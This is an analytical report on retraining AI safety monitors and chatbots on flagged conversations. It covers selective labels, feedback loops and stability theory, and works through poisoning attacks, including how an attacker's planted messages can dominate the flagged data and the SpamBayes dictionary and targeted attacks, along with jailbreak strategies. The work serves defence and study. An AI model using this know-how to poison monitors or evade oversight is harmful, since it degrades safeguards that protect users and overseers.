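# Risks of retraining models on the inputs their deployment monitors flagged

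## How flagged inputs become training data

Companies that offer an AI system to the public usually run a monitor beside it to inspect conversations and flag some of them for attention. The monitor can be a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), a set of rules or a human review process. The model that answers users or carries out tasks for them is called the served model. A flag can immediately stop an answer or send a conversation to a reviewer. Flagged conversations are also convenient training material for the next version of the monitor, and sometimes for the next version of the served model. This cycle of deploying, flagging, labelling, training and deploying again is called the retraining loop, or, within companies, a data flywheel. Spam filters and card-fraud detectors used it for years before chatbots existed.

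### One conversation, followed through the loop

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small cleaning firm is writing a safety leaflet for her staff. She asks a chatbot to play a chemistry teacher and tell her which products under a kitchen sink nobody should mix. The answer is vague, so she asks which mixture would hurt someone fastest. Her purpose is harmless, but her conversation resembles a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) because role-play is a common disguise for dangerous requests.

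The monitor first gives the conversation a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a linear probe that does this with little compute. The probe takes ψ, the numbers that represent the text inside the deployed model, and computes p = σ(W·ψ + b). Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the score can rise if a conversation becomes harmful. Suppose the cleaning conversation ends with a score of 0.83.

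The monitor flags a conversation when its score reaches a threshold that the company chooses. At a threshold of 0.80, the leaflet conversation gets a flag. A lower threshold would bring more false positives, harmless inputs that the monitor marks as harmful, and a higher one would bring more false negatives, harmful inputs that it fails to mark. A company may well choose the threshold based on how many flags it can accept. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT chats. They also used two classifiers in sequence. The first uses less compute and checks every exchange, then passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more compute. Only the second can block an answer. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. The final system, which they ran silently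 on real traffic, flagged 0.05% of it, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. At 0.05%, a million exchanges yield 500 flags, and nobody has any particular reason to look at the other 999,500 exchanges.

Flagged inputs are then labelled, and training treats the label as the truth, although the flag was only the monitor's guess. A staff member or another model may supply the label. If the queue is too long to label in full, a team may use active learning, which means labelling the examples that score as most informative or uncertain under the current model. This method picks out cases like the leaflet conversation, which scored just above the threshold. A reviewer with forty more to get through might see a role-play and the words about hurting someone fastest, and mark the conversation "harmful".

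Nobody labels the other 999,500 exchanges. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data where the true answer is known only for the cases the current system picked out. The company can count its false positives by reading the flagged exchanges, but it can't count its false negatives because they are in the traffic nobody reads. The usual remedy is an audit sample, a random share of the unflagged traffic that people also label.

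One labelled conversation is very little to train on, so the company may copy it many times or have a language model paraphrase it. The label that one tired reviewer gave to the chemistry teacher's safety leaflet is now attached to a thousand variants, some with plumbers or pool attendants instead. Engineers mix these with examples of harmless chats and train the monitor on them. Before release, they should try the new version on a reference test set, a fixed, curated collection of cases that every version must handle correctly. If the set contains no safety leaflets, the new monitor passes, goes live and gives the next request for one a score of 0.95.

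### Retraining the monitor and retraining the served model

The leaflet conversation could have gone into either of two training runs, and the consequences differ a good deal.

When a company retrains the monitor, each example needs little more than a yes-or-no label. A bad label directly affects only what the monitor then blocks or lets through, and the company can adjust the threshold or restore the old monitor without changing the model that users talk to. A bad label also does indirect damage, because the new monitor determines which conversations reach the labellers in the next round.

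Retraining the served model takes more work than retraining the monitor, because somebody has to supply the answer the model should have given, or at least say which of two answers was better. It also has wider effects, because the same model handles every other conversation, including the great majority that no monitor flags. If the training answer to the leaflet request was a refusal, the model will probably start to over-refuse, turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Evidence about one kind of retraining should therefore be applied to the other with care. The two also interact when a company trains the served model on conversations the monitor selected, because this builds the monitor's mistakes into the served model.

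### Where the flags come from

Automatic classifiers can flag more inputs than any human staff could because they check every input. They also repeat the same mistakes, and what they flag depends on what people previously trained them to flag.

Staff reviewers are slower and more expensive, but they can notice an attack unlike anything in the training data. If the company shows them only the inputs the classifier flagged, they can correct its false positives but won't see the attacks it missed.

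Users also flag responses through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and report forms. These flags are opinions from users who felt strongly enough to click. They carry information that a classifier cannot get, such as whether the answer was useful, but they have a history of causing trouble as training data for chatbots. Anthropic's help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists conversations "flagged for safety review" and material that users send through the feedback button as separate grounds for using a chat in training. Since changing its terms in 2025, Anthropic has applied a five-year retention period to feedback (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025).

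Outsiders influence which inputs get flagged. Users can submit a rating with one click, and anyone can deliberately trigger a classifier by typing something that looks suspicious.

### What Anthropic's terms allow

Anthropic's consumer terms show that the loop is more than a theoretical possibility, and successive versions show the permission getting wider.

Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), in effect from June 5 of that year, the company did not train on users' conversations by default. It made exceptions for conversations that users reported, for users who had opted in, and for conversations flagged for "Trust & Safety review". Anthropic could use the flagged conversations to detect and act on violations of its rules, "including training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". It also wrote that it separated flagged content from the user's ID in order to train "trust and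 safety classification models and internal generative models". Flagged conversations could therefore be used to train models that write text as well as monitors, though the word "internal" suggests that the generative models were for the company's own use.

Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training*, which took effect in December 2024, listed conversations flagged for violating the company's Usage Policy among the sources of training data for its large language models. The version that took effect in February 2025 kept this clause. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you*, however, reported that flagged prompts could improve the company's abuse detection "though not the models themselves".

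The larger change came in August 2025, when Anthropic moved its consumer accounts to an opt-out system, under which it trains on chats unless the user switches this off. Anthropic told users that taking part would make its detection systems "more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations". Sydney Wheeler of Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) that Anthropic may still process flagged or reported content after a user opts out. The new terms took effect on October 8, postponed from September 28 according to Anthropic's change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

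In the version of January 12, 2026, archived by the site ConductAtlas, Anthropic's exception reads: "Even if you opt-out, we will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement". It applies when a conversation is flagged for safety review, and the permitted purposes are detecting harmful content, enforcing policies and advancing AI safety research. Anthropic logged only two minor changes that January, neither about training, so this wording almost certainly dates from 2025. Compared with the 2024 clause, "may" has become "will", safety research has been added as a purpose, and "model improvement", with no indication of which models, has replaced the phrase about models for the Trust and Safety team. Users therefore cannot rule out that a flagged chat will help train the next Claude for one of the three permitted purposes.

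Anthropic kept the clause in the version of July 8, 2026, changing only how it numbers the two cases. ConductAtlas records one later version, dated September 10, which rewrote the disclosures for Korea and left the exception in place. Anthropic still gives the narrower account on its help page, where it says it "may use or analyze" flagged conversations to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". Both accounts can be true, since the help page may describe what the company does and the policy everything it reserves the right to do.

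According to Anthropic, when a flagged chat is used for training, the data include the entire related conversation and the user's custom styles and preferences, but not raw files from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copied them into the chat. One suspicious sentence can therefore add many pages of other text to a training set.

For business customers, who have separate terms, Anthropic itself has distinguished between the monitor and the served model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data, but said it would use the data to defend against new jailbreaks and to find and reduce false positives, which leaves room for retraining the monitor. Anthropic later offered eligible customers a temporary option under which it retains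 nothing. The real-time classifiers still run on those customers' traffic, but their flags are of little use as training data without the stored conversations.

### Why companies want to do it

The case for retraining on flagged attacks is strong, and *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) is its clearest early demonstration. Defences that researchers had presented as robust were repeatedly broken within hours of release. The paper proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each family of them as soon as a few examples appear, instead of looking for a defence that withstands every attack.

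The researchers tested the idea on six published jailbreak strategies. One hides the request in a cipher, another leads the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns, and a third fills the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind the same monitor, Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks the user's input before it reaches the model. The researchers gave the defence a handful of successful attacks from each strategy, or only one in the hardest case.

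Much of the training data came from the paraphrasing step, called jailbreak proliferation. A language model summarised the trick in the observed jailbreak, then wrote a new prompt that used it for a different harmful purpose. The researchers ran this step 1,000 times per strategy and combined the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks with an equal number of harmless WildChat queries. They trained the monitor on the mixture for one pass, then reset its threshold so that the system refused as often on the training data as before.

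With one observed example per strategy, the success rate of attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6% on average. It fell by 93.6% on variants the monitor had not seen, such as Morse code when the training examples used a Caesar cipher. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks still got through the retrained monitor without any paraphrases, compared with about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy. Of the four other methods Peng and colleagues tried, text-matching rules written by a language model did well against familiar attacks but noticeably worse against variants.

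All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat queries, though Peng and colleagues call the increase minimal for the retrained monitor. That is encouraging, but the test was easy. The WildChat queries had already been filtered for inappropriate content, so few of them would have resembled the leaflet request, which is the kind of query a retrained monitor is most likely to get wrong. The researchers also suspect that the monitor did well partly because they trained it on WildChat, which also supplied the test queries.

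The labels were also cleaner than a company could expect. The researchers assumed that someone can reliably tell afterwards which conversations were successful jailbreaks, and they used another model's judgement as the truth. Some of the paraphrases still went wrong. In one case, when asked for a jailbreak that would extract bomb-making instructions, the language model produced a request for help building a device to warn a community of an emergency. In a training set, that harmless request would be labelled as an attack. The researchers also warned that attackers who know how the defence adapts might design attacks around it, but left this to later work.

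By 2026, retraining the monitor was ordinary practice at Anthropic. Fable 5 came out with classifiers so broad that they caught almost every biology question and handed it to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic described rewriting the classifier's rules, building new training data from them and retraining it. Biology-related handovers fell by about 85% in its tests, so retraining can evidently reduce false positives as well as cause them. Anthropic does not mention using flagged conversations in the new training data, so this is a clear case of retraining a monitor but only a possible case of retraining one on the inputs it flagged.

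Refinement can also increase false positives. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, which restrict the model's use for developing frontier language models. A company spokesperson told the magazine that users might see more false positives "as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats".

### What can go wrong

Outsiders can influence the training set because any message the monitor flags may become a training example, and some of the people who write these messages will know that. In deliberate cases, called poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples in the training set so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. A method that turns one observed attack into a thousand paraphrases could multiply a planted example just as easily as a genuine one.

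Another risk, safety drift, can arise without an attacker. Each round of training can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, refuses harmless ones or misbehaves in other ways, and changes too small to block one release can add up over ten. A company that compares each version only with the one before it may never notice the total change.

Finally, errors can compound. Once the monitor has learned from the mislabelled leaflet, it flags other leaflets, and a reviewer who sees a high score beside each one has some reason to trust it. The resulting labels then go into the next training run. Missed attacks also persist, though less visibly, because the monitor does not flag them, so nobody labels them and the next version has no data showing that they were attacks.

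## Mathematical models of selection and repeated retraining

A few short formulas show how strongly flagging favours an attacker, and when repeated retraining stabilises or becomes a runaway feedback loop. Most come from research on lending, policing and statistics, so they need some adapting before they apply to a monitor.

### What flagging does to an attacker's share

Suppose an attacker sends a share e of all traffic, and the monitor flags each of these messages with probability q. It flags everyone else's messages with probability p. Out of N messages, the attacker then accounts for N·e·q flags and everyone else for N·(1 − e)·p. The attacker's share of the flagged data is therefore:

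eq / (eq + (1 − e)p)

An attacker might send one message in 10,000 (e = 0.01%) and write each one so that the monitor is certain to flag it (q = 1). If the monitor flags one in 1,000 of all other messages (p = 0.1%), then out of a million messages it flags all 100 of the attacker's and about 1,000 of the other 999,900. The attacker therefore wrote about 9% of the flagged data while sending only 0.01% of the traffic.

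Flagging multiplies the odds that a message came from the attacker by q/p, which is 1,000 here. A more precise monitor therefore makes the problem worse. Anthropic's older classifiers flagged 0.38% of traffic and its newer ones 0.05%. If those rates approximate p, the same 100 messages would make up 2.6% of the flagged data under the old system and 17% under the new one, because the new one produces fewer false positives to dilute them.

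The formula assumes that the company trains on every flagged item and weights them all equally, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If the company mixes in an equal number of harmless chats, as Peng and colleagues did, the attacker's share falls from 9% to 4.5%. If reviewers instead discard nine in ten of the attacker's messages and keep all other flags, it falls to 1%, which is still a hundred times the attacker's share of traffic. Careful review can also raise the share. If reviewers discard 900 of the 1,000 other flags as false alarms but miss the attacker's messages, the attacker supplies half of the remaining data.

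Planted messages can make up a large share of the retraining data without damaging the model. If reviewers label them correctly, the company may simply gain some useful examples of attacks. To cause damage, the attacker needs wrong labels, or messages that teach the model a misleading pattern even when labelled correctly. Experiments are needed to test whether real selection methods favour poisoned items as much as the formula suggests.

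### What the flagged data leave out

Selective labels can hide a very large difference in performance. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 messages and reviewers find that 300 of them are harmful. If the monitor missed another 30 harmful messages, it catches 91% of all harmful messages. If it missed 3,000, it catches 9%. The labelled data are the same in both cases because reviewers label only the flagged messages.

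*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining a monitor without the attacks it missed can make it worse at catching such attacks than it was before. The paper is about lenders, who learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan, but the mathematics is the same if flagging takes the place of lending.

Their example, applied to a monitor, has two kinds of message, x = −1 and x = 1. All are harmful, and 90% are of the first kind. The monitor has one adjustable parameter, θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It scores each message θx, flags it if the score is at least zero, and estimates the probability of harm as σ(θx). Raising θ therefore raises the estimate for the second kind and lowers it for the first. Training on labels for every message would set θ to 0, because the first kind is so much more common. But a monitor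 with θ above 0 flags only the second kind, and because all of those messages are harmful, retraining on them pushes θ up to B. This raises the estimated probability of harm for the attacks the monitor already catches and lowers it for the other 90%.

This is a constructed worst case. A monitor with more than one adjustable parameter could treat the two kinds separately, but it would still have no data on the first kind, so its scores for that kind would depend on whatever it happened to learn from other data. The example is more troubling because it requires neither an attacker nor any change in the traffic.

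Valdrighi and colleagues also proposed correcting for selective labels by giving each unlabelled case a range of possible probabilities and training the model against the worst value in that range. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method came closest of those tested to the performance of a lender who could see every outcome. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did no better than simple retraining on accepted applicants, so a longer history of flags probably doesn't solve the problem of selective labels.

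To narrow the ranges, however, the lender must know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, and it cannot learn this from labelled cases alone. In one additional test, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, the lending equivalent of an audit sample. Assuming a limit on how quickly risk changes looks harder to defend for language, where changing a few words can make a harmless request dangerous.

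*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a more favourable case, in which reviewers can find every mistake, including the missed attacks. In each round, annotators find the cases the current model gets wrong and add them to the training data. If the labels are perfect and the starting data is similar enough to the cases that matter, three rounds produce three models that, by voting on each case, reduce a small error rate to roughly its square. An error rate of 1% would fall to around 0.01%. After that, progress can stop, because a model that concentrates on new failures may get worse on older cases.

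Wrong labels do more harm in this set-up than in ordinary training. If a monitor has learned the correct rule perfectly and reviewers mislabel 1% of what they read, every disagreement between the monitor and the label is a reviewer's mistake, so a team that collects disagreements will collect only mistakes. Shirali and colleagues proved more generally that, with noisy labels, the collected data concentrate on mislabelled examples and stop representing the real population. Safety leaflets mislabelled "harmful", for example, would accumulate in the data.

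### Why a loop can run away

Selection also affects how a monitor divides its checks between different kinds of traffic. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem with an urn, a container of coloured balls whose contents change depending on which ball someone draws.

In their simplest model, one police officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded.

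If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. When the model starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols between the two areas is equally likely, and luck in the early days largely decides which one occurs.

If the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate gets a growing share of the patrols. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Starting from equal numbers of balls, B supplies 11 of every 21 new ones, or 52.4%, which would be a fair division of patrols. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the visits and supplies 54.8% of the new balls. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing. In the long run, with probability 1, every patrol goes to B.

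The researchers also ran the urn model with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the model ended up sending 100% of patrols to the busier one, although the underlying rates would have justified sending only 56.7%.

Information that does not depend on patrols greatly reduces the error in patrol allocation. When residents report crimes themselves, the neglected area keeps producing records. If reports and discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives area A 46.4% of patrols, still slightly below the correct 47.6%.

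The researchers removed this bias by discarding records in proportion to how often the officer visits each area. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, A will produce nine times as many discoveries as B even if crime is equally common in both, so the correction drops 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B. A company could also keep every record and weight each one by one over the chance of a visit, which is a standard method in survey statistics. In simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true rates. PredPol, a commercial policing program, did too when the researchers filtered its input data without changing the program itself.

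A monitor resembles the patrol model fairly closely when a company fixes the number of flags it will accept, because more flags for one kind of conversation then mean fewer for the others. Reviewers correspond to the patrol, and user reports to residents' calls. Fraud and hospital records can be used to check whether real systems behave similarly.

The reweighting does not carry over easily, because it needs every input to have some chance of review. A monitor with a fixed threshold gives inputs below the threshold no chance of review, and no weight can make up for the missing records. Valdrighi and colleagues tried an estimator built on weights of this kind, but it diverged in their lending simulation, which they think may be due to the threshold. A company would have to review some unflagged messages at random before it could use the method.

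Ensign and colleagues also assumed that an officer discovers crimes at their true rate. If reviewers wrongly mark a third of safety leaflets as harmful, a monitor trained on perfectly reweighted data will still learn that a third of them are harmful.

### When repeated retraining settles

In the urn model, crime rates stay the same whatever the officer does, but a monitor's data can change in response to the monitor. Attackers drop a trick once it stops working, ordinary users reword a question after a refusal, and reviewers who see a high score may be more likely to agree with it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general theory of predictions that affect the data later used to evaluate them.

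In the theory, a model has parameters θ, and D(θ) is the data that appear once that model is in use. Each round of retraining finds the model that best fits D(θ) and deploys it, which produces new data for the next round. A model is stable if retraining on D(θ) gives back the same model.

Whether the process reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit.
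- β measures how strongly a change in the data pulls on the training.
- γ measures how firmly a given set of data ties the training to one best model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, retraining settles on a single stable model. If it is 1 or more, or if the training problem lacks the smoothness or curvature that β and γ describe, retraining can fail to settle.

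The simplest case has only one number to learn. Suppose a monitor estimates how many role-play chats in a hundred are harmful, and suppose the true figure, m, is 1. Reviewers can see the monitor's scores. For every chat in a hundred that the last version considered harmful, they wrongly mark another s harmless chats as harmful. The next estimate is then m + s times the last one. Starting from zero, it develops as follows:

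| Round | Estimate with s = 0.5 | Estimate with s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |

With s = 0.5, the estimate settles at m/(1 − s) = 2. With s = 1.2, every round adds more than the one before, so the estimate diverges. It would pass 100 in the 17th round, but in practice it would have to stop at 100, where the monitor treats every role-play chat as harmful. In this example, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of s, so the general condition reduces to s < 1.

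The settled case shows why a stable model may not be a good one. The monitor estimates that two chats in a hundred are harmful, and the new labels also show two in a hundred, but one of those two labels is wrong. An engineer would see nothing in the data to suggest a problem. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

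A stable model also may not be optimal, which Perdomo and colleagues define as having the lowest error on the data the model itself produces. An optimal model is harder to find than a stable one, because a company sees the data a model produces only after deploying it. The two are close together when the data depend only weakly on the model. Even an optimal model may not be what the public would want, because a model can achieve low error in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning, which means predicting the existing data better, and steering, which means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. For example, a monitor that drove away everyone with an awkward but harmless question would have much easier traffic to classify.

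Thresholds can also violate this condition, which requires small changes in the model to produce small changes in the data. With a threshold, a tiny change in score can determine whether the system answers or refuses. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the correct value is 0 whenever the model's estimate is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining makes the estimate alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A monitor could behave like this if attackers abandon a trick as soon as the monitor blocks it. The next training set would contain no examples of the trick, the next version would let it through, and the attackers would start using it again.

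*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a company can escape such cycles and reach stability, no matter how the data react to its models, if it keeps a collection of successive models and picks one at random for each prediction. The collection is stable because no single model would have done better, on average, on the data the collection produced. When the training problem has the right curvature, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch is enough to build such a collection. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, this makes the estimates approach one half.

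This seems a good argument for keeping a monitor's old training data when new flags arrive. It is a weaker argument that the resulting monitor works well, since the guarantee is again about stability. The result also assumes that the company sees the true label for each example it draws, which is impossible with selective labels. Finally, the training methods that Farina and Perdomo analyse have guarantees for convex problems, which have no misleading local solutions, but training a large neural network is not a convex problem.

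### How much human labelling keeps a bias bounded

In many retraining loops, a model supplies some of the training labels. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out how far this can amplify a bias, such as a tendency to predict one category too often. In each round of their mathematical model, the training set gains h examples labelled by humans and k examples labelled by the current model. Engineers then train the next model on all the data collected so far.

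The result depends on δ, the largest difference between the bias of a trained model and the bias of the data it learned from. If δ does not grow as the training set gets larger, the total amplification never exceeds:

δ · (h + k) / h

This is another instance of the m + s case. In the long run, a fraction s = k/(h + k) of the data carries the last model's bias, and training adds at most m = δ more, so the sum converges to δ(h + k)/h. As long as people label some of the new data, s stays below 1 and the bias stays bounded. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. With no human labels, the formula gives no finite limit.

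A small δ is not guaranteed. Taori and Hashimoto describe a set of photographs in which nobody can tell nurses from doctors, and two thirds are labeled "nurse". The most accurate classifier would label every photograph "nurse". If it labels an equal number of new photographs and these are added to the data, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%. A model that assigned labels at random in the original proportions would be less accurate, but it would leave the share at 67%.

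Two of their experiments show how much this matters. In one, half the images showed dogs. After dozens of rounds with 80% model labels, the share of images that the classifier labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, well within the limit. In the other, a model labelled the gender of people in photographs of activities such as cooking. The data for the chosen activities were 70% female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 percentage points, the limit of 5δ lies beyond 100% and gives no protection. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time. Cutting the share of model labels to 50% reduced this only to 95%.

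In a third experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model chose randomly among likely words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the calculated limit. Taori and Hashimoto were not surprised, because this method does not meet the conditions of their theorem.

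A monitor with a threshold resembles the classifier that labels everyone a nurse. If two thirds of a group of similar messages are harmful, it may well flag all of them. The bound also assumes that the human-labelled examples are an ordinary sample of the traffic, but reviewers of flagged messages see only what the monitor selected. Labels from a reviewer who simply agrees with the monitor's score count toward k, the number of model-labelled examples. If reviewers do this for four flags in five, the limit is 5δ, even if the company believes all its labels are human.

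### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Mathematical guarantees against poisoning usually assume that the attacker corrupts a dataset once, before training starts. A retraining loop helps attackers because they can test each new version of the model and adjust what they send next. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops guarantees for this situation.

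In this mathematical model, examples arrive one at a time, and each has the same fixed probability of coming from the attacker. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, sees the trained model's exact parameters after every update and can submit anything within a permitted range. These assumptions deliberately favor the attacker, because a limit on what this attacker can achieve also applies to weaker ones.

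The guarantee, which they call a certificate, is an upper limit on the long-run average damage. To calculate it, they assign a number λ to every possible state of the model. Suppose the current damage plus the expected change in λ never exceeds some value c, whatever the model's state and whatever the attacker submits. The rises and falls in λ cancel out over many updates, so the average damage cannot exceed c either. Almost any choice of λ gives a valid limit, but it is hard to find one that gives a low limit. They did this for two problems: estimating an average and training a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an input.

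The selection formula matters because the error from retraining depends on the attacker's share of the flagged data, which can be much larger than their share of traffic. Suppose a model estimates an average by moving its estimate a small step towards each new example, and the attacker always submits values at a distance r from the true average. If the attacker supplies a share a of the examples, the estimate will end up wrong by about a·r. In the first example, the attacker supplies 9% of the flagged data, which gives an error of about r/11. A company that used the attacker's 0.01% share of traffic instead would calculate an error of r/10,000, which is too small by a factor of about 900.

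Bose and colleagues tested linear classifiers on pairs of image categories, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with the attacker supplying between 1% and 5% of the examples. None of their attacks exceeded the certificate's limit on damage. They also tested a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. This was a linear model on top of features from BERT, an older language model that was kept fixed.

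That setting is very different from a large language model. Retraining a served model can change billions of parameters in ways that are not additive, and the researchers leave deep learning from human feedback to future work. The closest match in a deployed system is probably a linear probe like the one that scored the cleaning-leaflet conversation. But the probe's inputs are numbers from inside the served model, which change when the company retrains that model. The probability of poisoning would also change, since it depends on p and q, which change with every new monitor.

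*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for individual predictions. The learner gives each prediction with a number η, and the prediction is certain to be correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training data and the learner can represent the true rule. The paper extends this guarantee to active learning, where the attacker can concentrate all the corruption on the examples whose labels the learner requests. The corrupted share of the labelled data is then much larger than that of the whole pool, which is the same concentration that the selection formula describes.

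The learner can give such a guarantee for an answer only if all the rules that fit the data well agree on it, and Balcan and colleagues proved that no other learner could do essentially better. Good rules disagree on borderline cases, so a request for a safety leaflet that sounds like a request for a poison is likely to get no guarantee, although it is the kind of message that a monitor flags and a company trains on.

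### From the formulas to a real system

Models like these are useful for ruling out general assurances. The example with two kinds of message shows that training on correctly labelled flags does not always improve a monitor, and the urn shows that a loop can go badly wrong without any attacker. The models also show what a company ought to measure. It can estimate p from its own logs and count how many labels come from people who had not seen the score. It could estimate s by running two versions of a monitor on random halves of its traffic and comparing the resulting labels.

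These models cannot show how often any of this happens. The value of s in the table is invented, and a small change in it is enough to turn harmless feedback into a runaway loop. The theorems about settling do not cover the training of large neural networks, which may be more or less stable than the worst cases suggest. Valdrighi and colleagues combine selective labels with data that change in response to the model, but none of these models also includes both an adaptive attacker and a large language model.

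Most of the worked examples also reduce a model's behaviour to one number. A real chatbot can become stricter about chemistry and more lenient about fraud in the same training run, and only experiments on real models can show which changes happen together.

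## Experiments on poisoning through retraining data

Researchers were poisoning spam filters in experiments long before companies retrained chatbot monitors. Those experiments, and later ones on images, network traffic and language models, test two questions that can't be settled from the formulas alone: whether selection favours an attacker's examples in practice, and whether those examples do harm when every label is correct.

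### Correctly labelled spam

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In the scenario, an organisation retrains the filter on its own mail, perhaps once a week. The attacker can send mail to the organisation but cannot change the labels, and all of the attacker's mail enters the training set correctly labelled as spam. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off.

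SpamBayes learns by counting words. It gives each word w a raw score between 0, for a word seen only in legitimate mail, and 1, for a word seen only in spam:

P(w) = f_S / (f_S + f_H)

Here f_S is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and f_H is the share of legitimate messages that do.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a customer's surname appears in 5 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. The attacker then sends 101 messages that contain the surname. It now appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98%, and still in only 0.1% of legitimate ones:

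P(w) = 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.1) ≈ 0.95

The surname has gone from being evidence that a message is legitimate to being strong evidence of spam, although nobody mislabelled any messages. Rare words are the easiest to shift in this way. Five attack messages would be enough to move the surname's score to 0.5, while all 101 would move a word found in 100 legitimate messages only to 0.5, and a word found in half of all the legitimate messages only to 0.04. Even at 0.5, a word no longer counts as evidence of legitimacy, because SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and judges each message by up to 150 words with more extreme scores.

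The attacker doesn't know which words future mail will contain, so the simplest attack message contains a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. They added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set. When each attack message contained 90,000 words common in online newsgroups, the retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings found in real messages.

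The attack barely changed how the filter treated spam, so an organisation that measured only how much spam got through would not have noticed it.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long, so long that anyone who checked message length would have spotted them. Nelson and colleagues calculated that 204 of the newsgroup messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the original 10,000 messages combined. At that ratio, the 101 messages that made up 1% of the mail supplied about three quarters of all the words the filter learned from.

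A targeted version of the attack needs less text. A company bidding for a contract might try to stop the customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending spam that contains the rival's name, products and employees. The researchers tested this by sending 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. (The paper gives this as 16% of the original inbox, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the rival's message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target messages. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 target messages. The targeted attack is still more worrying than the dictionary attack, since a defence that caught every dictionary message in a small trial could not tell the targeted messages from ordinary spam.

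A monitor built on a language model processes words in context, so a message containing a whole dictionary would probably not work on it in the same way. But the label on a flagged conversation also applies to the whole text and doesn't identify which part was harmful. If most of the training conversations that mention kitchen products are attacks, a monitor may learn to treat mentions of them as a sign of an attack, even if reviewers label every conversation correctly.

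### Getting chosen for labelling

Nelson and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker's mail reaches the training set. In active learning it may not, because the team labels only the examples the current model is most uncertain about. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability the model gives each category. With base-2 logarithms, a model that is 99% sure of one of two categories has an entropy of 0.08, and a model that is evenly split has an entropy of 1.

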